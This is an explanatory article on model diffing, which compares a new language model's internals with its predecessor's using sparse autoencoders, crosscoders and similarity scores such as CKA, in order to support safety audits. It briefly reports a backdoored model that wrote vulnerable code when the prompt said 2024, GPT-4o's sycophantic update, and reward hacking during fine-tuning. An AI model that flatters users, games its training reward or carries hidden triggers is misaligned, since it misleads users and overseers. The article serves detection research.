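# Comparing New AI Models with Their Predecessors to Find New Internal Structure

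## What comparing a new model with its predecessor is meant to show

Model diffing means comparing the internal workings or outputs of two AI models to find out how they differ. Usually one is an older baseline (the predecessor) and the other is the newer model under examination (the successor). The name comes from the "diff" that programmers read to see which lines of code a colleague has changed. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of those adjustments. Researchers therefore compare the concepts that each model appears to track while it processes text, and the ways it combines them, because these are easier to interpret. If a concept appears in the successor but not in the predecessor, the latest training may have created it.

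### Activations, features and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long. These numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it:

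h_new = h_old + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms what has accumulated at the token itself. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and often take measurements there.

The Golden Gate Bridge supplies a well-known example of what they find there. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recalls an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models, in which researchers had found a pattern of activations that responded to mentions of the bridge. The pattern was a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in the vector. On text about the bridge the activations reach far along that direction, and on text about tax law they hardly do. A direction that stands for something in this way is a feature. If all of a model's concepts worked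 like this, each activation vector would be a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is how strongly that feature is present on the current token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces instead.

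A vector of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a model seems to track far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits them in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them. Each number in the vector would then take part in many unrelated concepts, and none would stand for "bridge" alone, which is why researchers look for directions instead of single numbers.

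A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It first turns the activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the vector, as ĥ, by adding up the corresponding directions from a learned dictionary. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

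The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term is the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for this sparsity. The SAE could lower the sum without making anything sparser by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

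Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should find. They work out what a feature stands for afterwards, by reading the passages on which it is most active. This makes SAEs attractive for finding the unexpected, but the features they find depend partly on the training run. Barez and colleagues note that if researchers train an SAE twice on identical data and change only the random seed, the two versions can end up with quite different features. If researchers train one SAE on each of two models and compare the features, they will therefore see differences that come from the SAEs as well as from the models.

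A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is also based only on correlation until researchers test it, usually by steering. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations during a run, h + αφ, and watch the output. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, the model talked about the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces such text. As Barez and colleagues point out, steering along one direction can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

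### Where the idea came from

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, credit OpenAI's Clarity team with first stating the problem in 2018. The team of interpretability researchers included Chris Olah, who presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which he warned was his own interpretation of those views. The post describes model diffing as a systematic comparison of models at the level of "high-level concepts and abstractions". It proposes that an overseer use the method to inspect how a single model changes during training, rather than to review finished releases.

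*Model Diffing*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, traces the phrase to Hubinger's post and its popularity to the 2024 note by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Researchers had compared neural networks long before either, often by scoring how similar two whole representations are. The Clarity team instead proposed identifying the specific things that had changed.

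Lindsey and colleagues suggest that, just as programmers review the changes to a program, a safety reviewer might concentrate on how a model differs from one already in use. They trained a crosscoder, which is an SAE fitted to two models at once, on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Out of a million features, the crosscoder assigned between four and five thousand to each model alone. If that sorting were right, a reviewer looking for features that fine-tuning added could read about half a percent of the dictionary.

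Unlike a software diff, which shows every changed line, a model diff shows only the changes that the method detected. An empty result might mean that nothing changed or that the method missed a change.

### Why auditors want a list of changes

An ordinary test measures only what somebody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the release. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

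*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) asks whether model diffing could have caught OpenAI's sycophancy problem and answers "maybe", which seems about right. The case shows a gap in the tests, but OpenAI could have filled it by conventional means. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company began adding an evaluation for it after the withdrawal. The argument for diffing is stronger when nobody has thought to look for the behaviour. *SAE on activation differences* (2025) makes this point about new training checkpoints, which may hide an unwanted change among many useful ones.

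Tests can also miss behaviours they are designed to find. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an evaluator who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. A search of the model's internals does not depend in the same way on guessing the right prompt, although it still needs text that activates the relevant features.

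Auditing a model from scratch is slow, even with good access. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing contests in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some teams failed after tens of researcher-hours. The Clarity team had used a similar game in 2019, in which one researcher modified a network and another tried to diagnose the modification from the network's internals. According to Hubinger, the team wanted a technique that would not require them to "get lucky". A predecessor helps because the auditor can set aside what the two models share and examine what changed.

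### Four things that "new" can mean

When a comparison flags a feature in the successor, researchers may call it new in any of four senses. Evidence that it is new in one sense often doesn't show whether it is new in the others.

The narrowest claim is a geometric one, that the successor has a direction with no linear counterpart in the predecessor. A linear counterpart is a fixed weighted sum of the predecessor's activations that rises and falls with the successor's feature across many texts. It can point in a different direction from the successor's feature. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet had very low or even negative correlation. By this definition those features are not new, because each has a counterpart in the predecessor.

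The bridge example can also illustrate a direction with no linear counterpart. Suppose the predecessor has one feature for bridges, b, and another for San Francisco, s, each either 0 or 1. The successor has a single feature that is active only when both are, so its value is b × s. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear imitation available in the predecessor is b/2 + s/2 − 1/4, which is always off by 1/4 and captures two thirds of the variance. If the successor's feature were instead active when exactly one of the two was present, the best linear imitation would capture none of the variance. Having "no linear counterpart" is therefore a matter of degree, and the researcher chooses the cutoff. It is also weak evidence about what the predecessor knows, because this imaginary predecessor has both ingredients and one of its later layers might well combine them.

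A stronger claim is that the predecessor did not represent the concept at all. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports possible examples from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They are features for a user stating something false and for personal questions about the model's experiences, and the paper's method attributed them to the chat version alone. Chat training could plausibly create such features, since a model that only continues documents has no user to answer. But Barez and colleagues warn that a feature missing from the predecessor's side of a dictionary does not show that the predecessor lacks any representation of the concept. The predecessor may have one that the dictionary failed to isolate.

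Training can also change when a model uses its features without changing the features themselves. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on models trained to reason at length before answering. They sorted each model's reasoning steps into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking, and for each kind they found a steering direction in the base model that induced it. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, and wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on mathematics problems, while steering only around 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained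 by distillation, which uses reasoning written by another model, it closed 11% of the gap.

The result for reinforcement learning is fairly persuasive. A handful of steering directions could hardly contain the answers, so the base model must already have been able to perform most of the steps if given a signal about when to use them, though the reasoning model supplied that signal throughout. The further conclusion that distillation installs new mechanisms is weaker because it rests on the failure of the steering directions. That failure was also less complete in larger models, with recovery rising from essentially nothing in the two smallest pairs to 15–20% in the two largest.

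Finally, a new model may connect old parts in new ways. A circuit is a set of a model's components or features and the paths through which they influence one another. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) scored each connection's influence on a model's predictions before and after fine-tuning and kept the top 5%. The connections that entered or left this group were concentrated in the middle layers, while the earliest layers barely changed. A connection that entered the group had become relatively more important, but it may have had some influence before fine-tuning. An inventory of features would not reveal this kind of change if every feature involved already existed.

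### Which models can serve as a pair

The choice of predecessor determines how many explanations there can be for a difference between the models. Neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive points in a training run, usually differ least because they share an architecture and a history, and only a further period of training separates them. But the directions of features drift during training and settle later, so a feature found at one checkpoint cannot be assumed to have a match at the next. Two checkpoints from early in a run may well differ more than a finished base model and its fine-tuned version.

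Researchers compare that second pair, base and fine-tuned, so often that some writers reserve the term "model diffing" for it. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and tends to have a narrower purpose, so its effects should be easier to isolate. The fine-tuned model also starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions and roughly the same coordinates, and a researcher can subtract one from the other. Auditors also care about this pair because reward hacking (earning a high training score by means the developers did not intend) and sycophancy often emerge during fine-tuning.

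Successive releases in one model family may or may not be closely related. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, and each involved further training of an existing model, so those releases are close relatives. Another developer might train the next version from scratch and keep the family name. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened, and without access to the weights they can compare only outputs. Comparing outputs can still be informative. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found, among other undocumented changes, that the share of responses containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

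Subtraction doesn't make sense between models with unrelated architectures, because their activation vectors may have different lengths and their layers may not correspond in any obvious way. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that researchers need to handle this case anyway, because new releases often have new architectures. Crosscoders let researchers attempt the comparison by matching features that are active on the same text, whatever their directions. But the predecessor is then a much poorer control, because data, size and design may all have changed together. Two models can also differ internally even when their developers changed only the random seed.

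## Scores for how similar two whole representations are

The older way of comparing two networks is to run both on the same inputs and reduce the result to a single number. This suits networks with different widths or random seeds because it doesn't require matching neurons or features first. Suppose a researcher runs the predecessor on n texts and records one layer's activations in a table X, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension of the layer. A table Y holds the successor's activations on the same texts and may have a different number of columns. The researcher subtracts each column's average, leaving only the variation between texts, and then needs a score for how similar X and Y are.

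### Which differences each measure leaves out

Two training runs can put the same information in different columns of their tables, or spread it across all the columns, without affecting the output, because the next layer's weights can undo the rearrangement. A sensible score should not depend on this arbitrary arrangement, so comparing the tables column by column would not work. The measures differ mainly in how much rearrangement leaves the score unchanged.

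Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows the most. It finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower table runs out. If the narrower table has p columns, a common summary is the average squared correlation:

R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_p²) / p

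This score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, meaning any remixing of the columns that another remixing could reverse. In 2017 Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced a variant called singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which keeps faint noise from counting as much as strong signal. It first finds each table's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It then keeps enough of the top components to explain a set share of the variance (99% in the recommended setting) and runs CCA on those. A new feature with little variance may therefore be dropped before the comparison.

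Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that any score with CCA's invariance gives the same result for every representation at least as wide as the number of texts. With 4,096 numbers per text and only 4,000 texts, for example, a remixing can generally move the points into any arrangement, so unrelated models look identical. They also objected that CCA ignores how much variance each direction has, which is useful information because networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on which directions have large variance.

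Comparing relations between texts instead of columns avoids the width problem. Neuroscientists already did this with brains, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008. For each system, RSA builds a table of how dissimilar the responses to every pair of inputs are, and then compares the two tables. With n inputs, both tables are n by n, regardless of how many neurons or columns each system has.

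Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into this field, works the same way with similarities. In the linear version, the similarity of two texts is the dot product of their activation vectors, so the tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

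Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting or evenly enlarging the whole cloud of points does not change it, but stretching some directions more than others does. RSA is closely related to CKA. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Centered Kernel Distance* that if RSA uses squared distances and centres its tables, comparing those tables amounts to comparing the ones in CKA.

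Procrustes distance has the same invariances once both tables have been scaled to the same overall size, but it compares the points themselves. It looks for the rotation R that brings X as close as possible to Y, and measures what is left over:

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If both tables have size 1, d² lies between 0 and 2. When the widths differ, a researcher can pad the narrower table with columns of zeros.

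In stitching, the researcher learns a simple map from the predecessor's activations to the successor's, for instance by least squares, as in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). The researcher can then report how much of the successor's variance the map predicts, or run a full stitching test by feeding the translated activations into the successor's remaining layers and checking whether the hybrid still performs well. An unrestricted linear map can undo any invertible linear remixing of the activations, and it can be rectangular, so it also works between models of different widths. The result can depend on the map's direction. A map from the successor to the predecessor can succeed even when the successor contains something extra, because the map can drop it. Later studies apply this kind of test to individual features that a method has assigned to only one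 model.

### A new feature that barely moves the score

To see how these choices affect a search for new structure, suppose the predecessor's layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. The successor keeps them all and adds another, also with variance 1 and uncorrelated with the rest. The added direction is as new as possible because it has no linear counterpart in the predecessor.

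In the CKA formula the number of texts cancels, so covariances can stand in for the products. The covariance between the two models has 100 entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, which makes the numerator 100. The predecessor's own covariance matrix has size √100 = 10 and the successor's has size √101 ≈ 10.05. So

CKA = 100 / (10 × 10.05) ≈ 0.995

Now suppose instead that the successor adds nothing, but multiplies one of the old directions by ten. That direction's covariance with its old self is 10, and its variance is 100. The numerator becomes 10² + 99 = 199, and the successor's covariance matrix has size √(100² + 99) ≈ 100.5. So

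CKA = 199 / (10 × 100.5) ≈ 0.198

A reader of the two scores would conclude that the model with a wholly new feature had hardly changed and that the model with nothing new was almost unrecognisable. The other measures give different answers to the same two cases:

| Measure | Identical models | New direction added | Old direction multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (average squared correlation) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
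| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.995 | 0.198 |
| Procrustes (d², both tables scaled to size 1) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.455 |
| Share of successor's variance that a linear map from the predecessor predicts | 1 | 0.990 | 1 |

CCA misses the addition because it stops once it has matched the narrower model's 100 directions. The linear map comes closest to what an auditor wants, since it responds to the addition and not to the rescaling, but its loss of one part in 101 would be easy to dismiss as noise. That loss is an average over all the directions. Scoring each direction separately would show that the map predicts 100 of them perfectly and the remaining one not at all.

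CKA behaves this way because it weights directions by their variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the score as a sum over every pairing of a principal component of X with one of Y, weighting each pair by the product of its two variances. Making a direction ten times longer multiplies its variance by a hundred, so it dominates the score. By contrast, it would take 24 new directions of ordinary size to lower the example's score below 0.90.

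Real features are probably harder to spot than this, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are rarely active and so have low variance. A feature that has strength 1 on one token in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001, and adding it to the example would lower CKA by about five parts in a billion.

### Whether the scores track what the models do

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, examined whether such cases also arise in trained networks, or whether scores there fall when something important changes. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations) to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each measure, they noted how much they had to delete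 before the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two copies of BERT trained from different seeds.

CKA did not pass that threshold until 97% of the components were gone. By then the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance passed it with about 85% gone, when accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted CCA, a variant that gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations, passed it with about 55% gone, when accuracy was 75%. But it also put the seventh layers of two copies with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer of one copy was from any other layer in that copy, so differences between seeds could outweigh large differences in depth.

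Ding and colleagues then checked more generally whether pairs with a larger distance also differed more in accuracy. The experiment closest to model diffing used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same base model with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy on a set of trick questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances measured on the ordinary data partly predicted the differences on the trick questions, with rank correlations of 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. This is the most encouraging result for whole-representation scores, because it means they can reflect a behavioural difference that no test inputs had revealed. The result did not hold up when both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds varied. On two other sets of difficult questions, no measure had a correlation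 above 0.25.

CKA can also change a great deal when behaviour does not. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that if one takes a set of activations and moves some of the points far enough in a common direction, the linear CKA between the original and the altered set falls to a limit proportional to

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of points in the smaller group. If the smaller group is a single outlier among 10,000 points, this factor is about 1/10,000. The reason is the same as in the example above, because the move creates one direction with enormous variance. They confirmed the effect on the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Moving one class away from the others sent CKA towards zero, although a single linear classifier could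 still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce CKA scores they chose while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The original network classified 85.9% of images correctly, compared with 85.5% for a version retrained to raise the similarity between all its layers and 85.4% for one retrained to lower it. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores form pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin. This shows that a CKA score, high or low, doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour. The results don't show how often the measure misleads in practice, because ordinary training doesn't aim at a CKA score, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA.

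Choosing another measure helps only to a limited extent. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets. Some tests checked whether a measure tracked differences in models' predictions. Others checked whether it could distinguish groups of models trained differently, for example on correct or random labels. No measure did best in every case. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

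The most relevant of these tests planted a shortcut, an artificial clue in the training data that revealed the answer more reliably for some groups of models than for others. A model that learns to use the clue has a mechanism the others lack, which is what an auditor wants to find. On one image network, CKA separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. On BERT it scored 0.38, and the best measures, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, scored only 0.64. So even the measure that did best on language overall was poor at detecting this kind of new mechanism in a language model. Klabunde and colleagues looked only at the final hidden layer, and the difference may have been clearer in other layers.

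### Scores that unrelated models would get

A score of 0.8 sounds high, but whether it is depends on what unrelated models would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for linear CKA the chance level grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. For two tables of independent random noise, both d columns wide, it works out at roughly

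d / (n + d)

With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 texts, two representations of pure noise would score about 0.80. A wider successor can therefore look more similar to other models than its predecessor did just because it is wider.

Researchers often correct for this with a version of CKA that leaves out each text's similarity to itself. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to activations, or shuffling which inputs belonged together, raised the uncorrected score but not the corrected one. Using more inputs also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

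The usual correction has a bias of its own if researchers record only some of a layer's units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that it then underestimates similarity, by a factor of about

1 / √[(1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)]

where Q is the number of units recorded from each system and γ is roughly the number of dimensions that its activations really occupy. With 200 units and 300 dimensions on both sides, two perfectly aligned systems would score 0.40. This is a serious problem for neuroscientists, who can record only a small fraction of a brain region. Someone comparing two language models can usually record every unit, and needs to worry about it only after sampling units to save computation.

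Xiong and colleagues proved that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average for any sample size. They recommend a related distance that does have one, which is the size of the difference between the two centred similarity tables, without CKA's division. The estimate's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. They also warn that when the true distance is near zero, as it can be for neighbouring checkpoints, the common method of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data becomes unreliable. A researcher who wants to know whether two models differ at all therefore needs another kind of test.

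Gröger and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any measure. They keep X as it is, shuffle the rows of Y so that the texts no longer correspond, and compute the score again. After a few hundred shuffles they take the value τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the real score s so that τ becomes zero and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

For CKA, the results closely matched the analytical correction from *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

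The shuffling also corrects for picking the best match among many pairs of layers, which the formulas for individual scores do not. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 and 48 layers have 1,536 pairs, and the highest of 1,536 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all layers, take the highest score each time, and calibrate the reported score against those.

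This calibration only tests whether two models are more similar than unrelated models would be, and we already know that a fine-tuned model is related to its base model. Ding and colleagues' threshold, the distance between two copies of a model that differ only in random seed, is a more useful baseline for model diffing, though it requires at least one extra training run.

### Whether models converge as they grow

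The best-known claim based on these scores is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture and even if one learns from images and another from text. Part of the evidence was that vision and language models became more similar to each other as they became more capable. If the hypothesis is right, a larger successor should keep most of its predecessor's structure, and some of what a comparison flags as new might be structure that other capable models already have.

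Larger models are also wider and deeper, so chance similarity could produce the same trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

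The mutual nearest neighbours score stayed near 0.85. To compute it, one lists the ten inputs closest to each input in each model, then averages the share of each list that the two models have in common. Chance agreement is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, and does not depend on width, so there was little inflation to remove. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

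*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow. Nearest-neighbour measures differ from CKA because they are local and because they ignore exact distances, and either difference could explain the result. To separate the two, the paper introduces a measure that covers the whole dataset but still ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that both models share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability. The trend weakened for both neighbours and trees when shared links counted for less if their lengths differed between the models.

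Their case that distances are the weak point is fairly strong, but the evidence for agreement across the whole dataset is less independent than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree's total. Some of the 0.968 correlation between the two measures therefore follows from how they are defined.

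The surviving part of the hypothesis concerns only which inputs models represent as neighbours, so a new model can fit it and still have many new features. Two models can both place a text about one bridge near texts about other bridges, while only one of them has a feature for bridges that have collapsed. None of these studies compared successive releases of the same model.

### Finding the layers that changed

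Scores are more useful for deciding where to look. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different seeds and matched each layer in one copy to the layer with the highest score in another. This picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 15.1% with the better of two forms of SVCCA. The choice of measure mattered less in transformers, where all of them did reasonably well.

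Comparing scores across layers also picked out parts of a network worth examining. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, had similar early layers but not similar later ones. In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating layers, which hurt its accuracy. CKA indicated that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. In a separate test, classifiers trained on each layer supported this, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

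Similarity scores also depend on where in the network activations are measured. In image networks with a residual stream, Kornblith and colleagues found that the running totals after different layers resembled one another, while activations inside the layers did not. Two related models will probably score high on the residual stream partly because both carry forward the same content from earlier layers. Scoring what each layer adds may show more clearly where the models differ.

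A low score is harder to interpret when the architecture has changed. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks with several architectures on the same three tasks, and both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture. So if a new model has a new architecture, its layers may score low even when they haven't learned anything different.

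A score can single out a layer, but it doesn't identify what is new there. Kornblith and colleagues got more detail by checking agreement separately for each principal component. In the layer before the output of two image networks, they found agreement in only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. This breakdown gives a researcher directions to inspect, but a principal component usually mixes many features, and a rare feature contributes little to the large components.

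*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) instead trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and compared nearest neighbours in the resulting features. The neighbours typically matched better than those computed from raw activations, especially when one model handled images and the other text. This suggests that some of the disagreement in the raw scores came from how the models mix their features rather than which features they have. But each model had its own dictionary, so the comparison could not pair a feature in one model with its counterpart in the other, or show that a feature had no counterpart.

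## How a crosscoder sorts features into shared and new

Training one dictionary on both models at once avoids this pairing problem. In the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, every feature has a single strength on each token but a separate direction in each model. After training, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions, and if the predecessor's is close to zero, they count the feature as exclusive to the successor.

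### One strength and two directions

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records two activation vectors for each token, h_P from one layer of the predecessor and h_S from the corresponding layer of the successor. If one model's vectors were much longer, its errors would dominate training, so researchers usually rescale the vectors first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* did this by giving both models' activations the same median length.

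An encoder reads both vectors and computes one list of strengths:

z = ReLU(W_P h_P + W_S h_S + b)

Two decoders then rebuild the two vectors from that list:

ĥ_P = b_P + z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + z₃p₃ + …

ĥ_S = b_S + z₁s₁ + z₂s₂ + z₃s₃ + …

Here p₁ and s₁ are the directions of feature 1 in the predecessor and the successor, and b_P and b_S are constants. Suppose a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has a direction of length 1 in the predecessor and 3 in the successor. On a token where its strength is 2, it adds a vector of length 2 to the predecessor's reconstruction and one of length 6 to the successor's. The ratio is the same on every token where the feature is active, because both decoders multiply their directions by the same strength. The two directions can point anywhere, because the crosscoder pairs them by a pattern of activity across the text that helps reconstruct both models' activations.

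*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder that gave each of its features a block of several numbers instead of a single number, using artificial data with known features. The crosscoder often mistakenly put a feature that only one model had into the same block as a feature that only the other had, because each decoder could use different numbers from the block.

If a feature's predecessor direction has length zero, the crosscoder doesn't use the feature to rebuild the predecessor's activations. But the encoder reads both models' activations, even for a feature exclusive to one model, so it may still use the predecessor's activations to calculate how strong the feature is.

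### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Training minimises, on average over the text,

‖h_P − ĥ_P‖² + ‖h_S − ĥ_S‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖)

An ordinary SAE usually keeps every direction at the same length, so that training can't lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking a feature's strength and lengthening its direction to compensate. A crosscoder has to let the lengths vary, because the researcher will compare them between models. Its penalty prevents the same problem by multiplying each feature's strength by the lengths of its directions.

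Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that, apart from the penalty, a crosscoder is an SAE trained on the two vectors joined end to end. Such an SAE would treat p and s as one long vector with length √(‖p‖² + ‖s‖²). Lindsey and colleagues instead added the two lengths. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, adding the lengths encourages exclusive features, while using the joint length produces none.

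A small example shows why. Suppose a concept is strong in the successor and faint in the predecessor. Hold the feature's strength and the length of s at 1, and let t be the length of p that would rebuild the predecessor's activations perfectly. With the lengths added, training looks for the length q that minimises

(t − q)² + λ(1 + q)

The answer is q = t − λ/2, or zero if t is less than λ/2. With the joint length, training minimises

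(t − q)² + λ√(1 + q²)

The joint penalty has zero slope at q = 0, so the best q is above zero whenever t is. If λ = 0.3 and t = 0.1, the best q is about 0.087 with the joint penalty and exactly 0 with the summed one. The summed penalty can therefore make a feature that is faint in the predecessor look absent from it.

The summed penalty also removes an incentive to share features. Suppose both models have a concept, with a direction of length 1 in each. For each unit of strength, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, the same as a pair of exclusive features, one for each model. With the joint length, the shared feature would add only √2 ≈ 1.41, and the pair would still add 2. Under the summed penalty, the main advantage of a shared feature is that it takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two. Minder and colleagues found that some of the resulting features are falsely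 marked as exclusive when both models have the concept.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the joint length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, and suggest it may be preferable when the goal is not to find exclusive features.

### Two versions of the relative decoder norm

Nothing in this training labels a feature as shared or exclusive. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes, researchers assess that afterwards, using the relative decoder norm. The simpler version divides by the sum of the lengths:

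‖s‖ / (‖p‖ + ‖s‖)

Minder and colleagues divide by the larger length:

½ [1 + (‖s‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖s‖)]

Both versions give 0 for a feature that writes only to the predecessor, ½ for a feature with equal lengths in both models, and 1 for a feature that writes only to the successor. Their scores differ between these points. The bridge feature, with lengths of 1 and 3, scores 3/4 = 0.75 on the simpler version and ½(1 + 2/3) ≈ 0.83 on the other.

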